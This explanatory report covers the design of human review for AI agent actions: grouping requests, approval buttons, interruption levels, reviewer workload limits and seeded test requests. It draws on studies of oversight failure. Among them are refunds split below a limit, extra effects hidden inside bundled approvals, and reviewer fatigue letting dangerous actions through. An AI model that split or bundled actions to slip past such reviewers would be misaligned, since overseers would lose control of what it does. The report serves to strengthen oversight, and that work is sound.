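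The price changes belong together because they are part of the same task and have the same kind of consequence. The owner can read the supplier's new price list once and check every change against it. A 60% cut will also stand out in a column of 5% rises. Grouping also saves time. If each request takes 33 seconds to review, and 20 of those seconds are spent on background that all the requests share, ten separate requests take 330 seconds and a group of ten takes 150.

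Requests also belong together when the harm shows only across several steps. Twenty refunds of $45 each fall below a $50 limit, but the owner would want to know that they all went to one account. Hossain and colleagues tested software for detecting violations of this kind. It detected 69 of 80 with the accumulated record of earlier steps and 16 of 80 without it. As with drug-safety reports, the software can check each refund when it arrives and show the earlier ones beside it.

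The refund, the email and the deletion should each get their own request, because a reviewer working through price changes could easily approve any of the three without checking it. *ZeroGate* (2026), a proposed design for software that governs agents, warns that approving a whole sequence of steps as one task can hide an extra effect. In its example, permission to deploy new software doesn't cover notifying a new outside recipient about it.

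Grouping by consequence worked badly when users had to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, standing rules blocked less overreach than deciding on every action and didn't clearly save time. People with standing rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including setup, compared with 142 for those who decided on every action, a difference that could be due to chance. Standing rules also require software to sort actions into the right categories. In a simulation with real tool descriptions, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. This is a reason to keep showing people the actual requests, though nobody has tested whether they judge similar requests better side by side.

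### A decision for each item

A screen that lists 37 price changes can require a separate decision on each or offer one "approve all" button. The choice matters most for items the reviewer never reaches. If the reviewer checks 25 changes and then takes a phone call, the other 12 stay on hold when each needs its own decision, but one click on "approve all" approves them unread.

Separate decisions also let the owner reject one price and approve the rest. Wang and colleagues describe products that add a third option, editing an action before approving it. The owner could then correct a misplaced decimal point without making the agent start again.

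Even if each change has its own button, a hurried owner can click "approve" 37 times without considering each change. A sensible compromise is to allow "approve all" only for changes that are easy to undo and that software has checked against a fixed limit, such as a maximum price change of 10%. If another system accepts several changes only as a single request, the approval screen should list every change in it.

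### Order, pace and breaks

Reviewers should see the riskiest requests first, because they may pay less attention to later ones, as programmers did with the last file in the code review experiment. Software can shuffle requests of equal risk so that the same kind doesn't always come last. This spreads missed problems more evenly across the kinds of request but won't necessarily reduce them.

No study supports a universal limit on session length. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser and colleagues found that professional baggage screeners' performance didn't drop during a 60-minute simulated task, with or without breaks, though breaks reduced their distress. They also describe a 2019 experiment in which novices performed equally well whether they took ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked.

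Airport screeners caught less over time mainly when images came quickly. A team can therefore limit pace more strictly than session length, and let reviewers stop when they feel tired. It can use seeded tests to check whether its own reviewers catch less late in a session.

### How much to interrupt

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends three levels of delivery. The agent carries out low-risk actions and logs them, sends a notification about medium-risk ones without stopping, and waits for approval of high-risk ones. This scale is easy to follow but leaves out urgency. For example, deleting old customer records is high-risk but can wait until evening, so the agent can request approval without interrupting the reviewer.

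| | The decision can wait | The decision is urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or easy to undo | Act and log it | Act and send a quiet notification |
| Serious or hard to undo | Hold the action and add it to a list | Hold the action and interrupt the reviewer |

The hospital trials of pop-ups support the bottom row. If a listed request is about to expire, the software can interrupt the reviewer.

The guide also suggests learning from users' behaviour, so that the agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is reasonable for web searches, but for riskier actions it could give the agent permanent permission because the user carelessly approved requests for months.

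### What the message should contain

A reviewer who returns after several hours may not remember what the agent was doing. A command such as `python3 setup.py` won't remind them, and neither will "Send email?". The shop owner needs something more like this:

- **You asked:** "Pass on the supplier's increase and tell the customers it affects."
- **Action:** Send the saved email to 400 customers.
- **Effect:** Twelve of them have never bought an affected product.
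- **Undo:** Nobody can unsend the email.
- **Since the request:** The supplier changed two prices at 14:40.
- **If you don't answer:** The email stays unsent, and the agent keeps updating product pages.

The first three lines follow the principles behind Hossain and colleagues' consequence display. That display quotes the user's instructions word for word, takes the details of the action from the system's records rather than the agent's description, states the combined effect in one place, and links that statement to the supporting evidence. Participants answered 82% of comprehension questions correctly with this display and 57% with a plain prompt. They also found the display more demanding, with an average workload score of 43 out of 100, compared with 27 for the plain prompt.

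The last three lines are for a reviewer who has been away. Nobody has tested whether they help.

A clear summary can mislead reviewers if it is wrong. When the software that tracks earlier steps had only partial records, it detected 51 of 80 cross-step violations instead of 69. Hossain and colleagues recommend marking missing evidence as missing and suggest testing whether reviewers notice deliberately false summaries.

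### Sending sensitive actions to Slack

Engineers at the self-driving technology company Nuro disliked watching for approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Kai Zhou, a software engineer there, started building a tool that sent each action Claude Code proposed to a small AI model. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent only the sensitive ones to the messaging service Slack for a person to review.

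Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which does a similar job. He now runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when necessary. Engineers at Nuro still block the most dangerous commands outright, and Zhou checks the code reviews Claude writes for his colleagues before they go out.

Anthropic published this account to promote its product, and it includes no figures on what reviewers caught in Slack. It shows, however, a team dividing actions by risk without making someone watch the screen. Filtering alone may not make the workload manageable. If four sessions each took 200 actions a day, a tool that passed on 10% would still send 80 requests a day to Slack.

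### Limits on each reviewer's load

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend a maximum review load for each person, risk level and period. They don't propose a number, and a team would have to work out its own:

daily limit = minutes available for review × share of them to fill ÷ minutes per careful review

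A reviewer who has two hours a day, needs two minutes per request and keeps 20% of the time free for surges can handle 48 requests a day. If agents send 70, the backlog grows by 22 a day unless the reviewer starts to skim. After a five-day week, 110 requests are waiting, which is more than two days' work.

Reid and colleagues list three responses to overload:

- **Slow the agents.** They have to start fewer tasks, because delaying the same number of requests only moves the backlog.
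- **Pause low-priority work.** If 25 of the 70 requests come from agents doing optional jobs, pausing them brings the load down to 45.
- **Add reviewers.** Each request should still go to one named person, as the Houston study of hospital alerts suggests. New reviewers also need time to learn the work.

One suggestion for spotting overload early is to track how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each request and the share of deliberately planted problems that reviewers catch. The software should never approve the remaining requests just because the queue is full.

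Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated review without a limit on the number of requests. An AI model rated the risk of 125 actions by coding agents to determine which went to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes on the first 25 items, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further item, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. In that version, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64%.

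This result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed, so it can't show how quickly real people tire. Even the best setting gave the reviewer 80 items, more than three times the number they could review reliably, because the AI model was poor at picking out dangerous actions. The right load therefore depends on how well the model picks out those actions as well as the reviewer.

### Seeded tests

Airports have far more experience with seeded tests than anyone who deploys AI agents. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 baggage screeners at a European airport over four years. Fake items appeared in 2.9% of the X-rays. Screeners pressed a button when they suspected something, and the system immediately showed them whether the item was fake.

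The researchers compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real forbidden items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake items had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than they found of the fake ones. A seeded score is therefore better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats someone would catch.

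Small tests are imprecise. The standard Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for a catch rate p measured on n seeded items, with z equal to 1.96:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Seeded items | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 55% to 65% |

With 20 items, a team can't tell a reviewer who misses most problems from one who catches three-quarters of them. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Decisions about someone's job or retraining need at least 80%, which took 159 to 324 tests, depending on the period. Later years required more tests because most screeners scored so highly that the tests barely distinguished them.

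Someone who reviews 50 agent requests a day, 2.9% of them seeded as tests, would need about 14 working weeks to complete 100 tests. A small team can get a useful figure sooner by pooling everyone's results, but it won't learn which reviewers are struggling.

**Realism.** In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 test images and judged that 34% had a visual flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws may score well without getting better at finding weapons. Test requests seeded among an agent's real ones should therefore match their format, timing and subject. They should also vary in difficulty, since an obviously destructive command doesn't test whether reviewers would notice an email to the wrong customer. Reid and colleagues suggest reusing past near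 misses, after someone with plenty of time has established the right answer.

Seeding, or adding test requests with known problems, makes problems more common, which tends to make reviewers flag more requests. If 0.5% of real requests are harmful and 2.9% of all requests are seeded, reviewers see a problem in about 3.4% of requests, nearly seven times as often as without seeding. Airports want this effect because it keeps screeners alert. But the measured catch rate applies only while seeding continues, and false alarms probably rise too. The team should measure false alarms on a sample of real requests that someone has carefully confirmed as harmless.

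As in Anthropic's test, a seeded request must never be able to run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes seeding wrong but harmless actions and blocking them before they take effect. After the reviewer responds, the software should reveal the test and show the original request for a real decision, just as airport screeners re-examine the bag without the fake item. It should also discard any "always allow" rule that the reviewer created by approving the test.

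Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank should have to classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings imply if the bank's records show that people approve the agent's actions by reflex.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could separate the effects of delay, batch size and notification channel by randomising each one independently. Participants would give an agent a task on a project they know well, then turn to other work. The simplest version has two settings for each feature:

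| Feature | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the request appears | None | Four hours |
| Requests shown together, each with its own decision | 1 | 20 |
| Channel | Pop-up | Inbox |

This makes eight combinations, and each participant would get one at random. The agent should follow a script, so researchers know which requests are harmful and can create 20 at once instead of waiting for a batch to fill. People will open the inbox later than the pop-up, so the software should record when each request appeared, when the participant opened it and when they decided. Researchers would compare catch rates, false alarm rates and time to decision, and count unanswered requests separately from refusals.

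Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% would take about 390 harmful requests on each side of a comparison, or 780 in total. The same 780 would serve all three comparisons, because every request contributes to each. If 2% of requests were harmful and each person reviewed 200, the experiment would need about 195 people. It might need 250, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. At 33 seconds per request, each person would spend just under two hours reviewing. Testing whether large batches lower the catch rate more after a long delay would take about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

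The analysis should not rely on d′ alone, because d′ assumes equal spreads. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* found unequal spreads and recommends dₐ, a related measure that allows for them. With the spreads it found, a screener whose false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1% only because they became more cautious about flagging would appear to gain 0.4 in d′, despite being no better at spotting threats.
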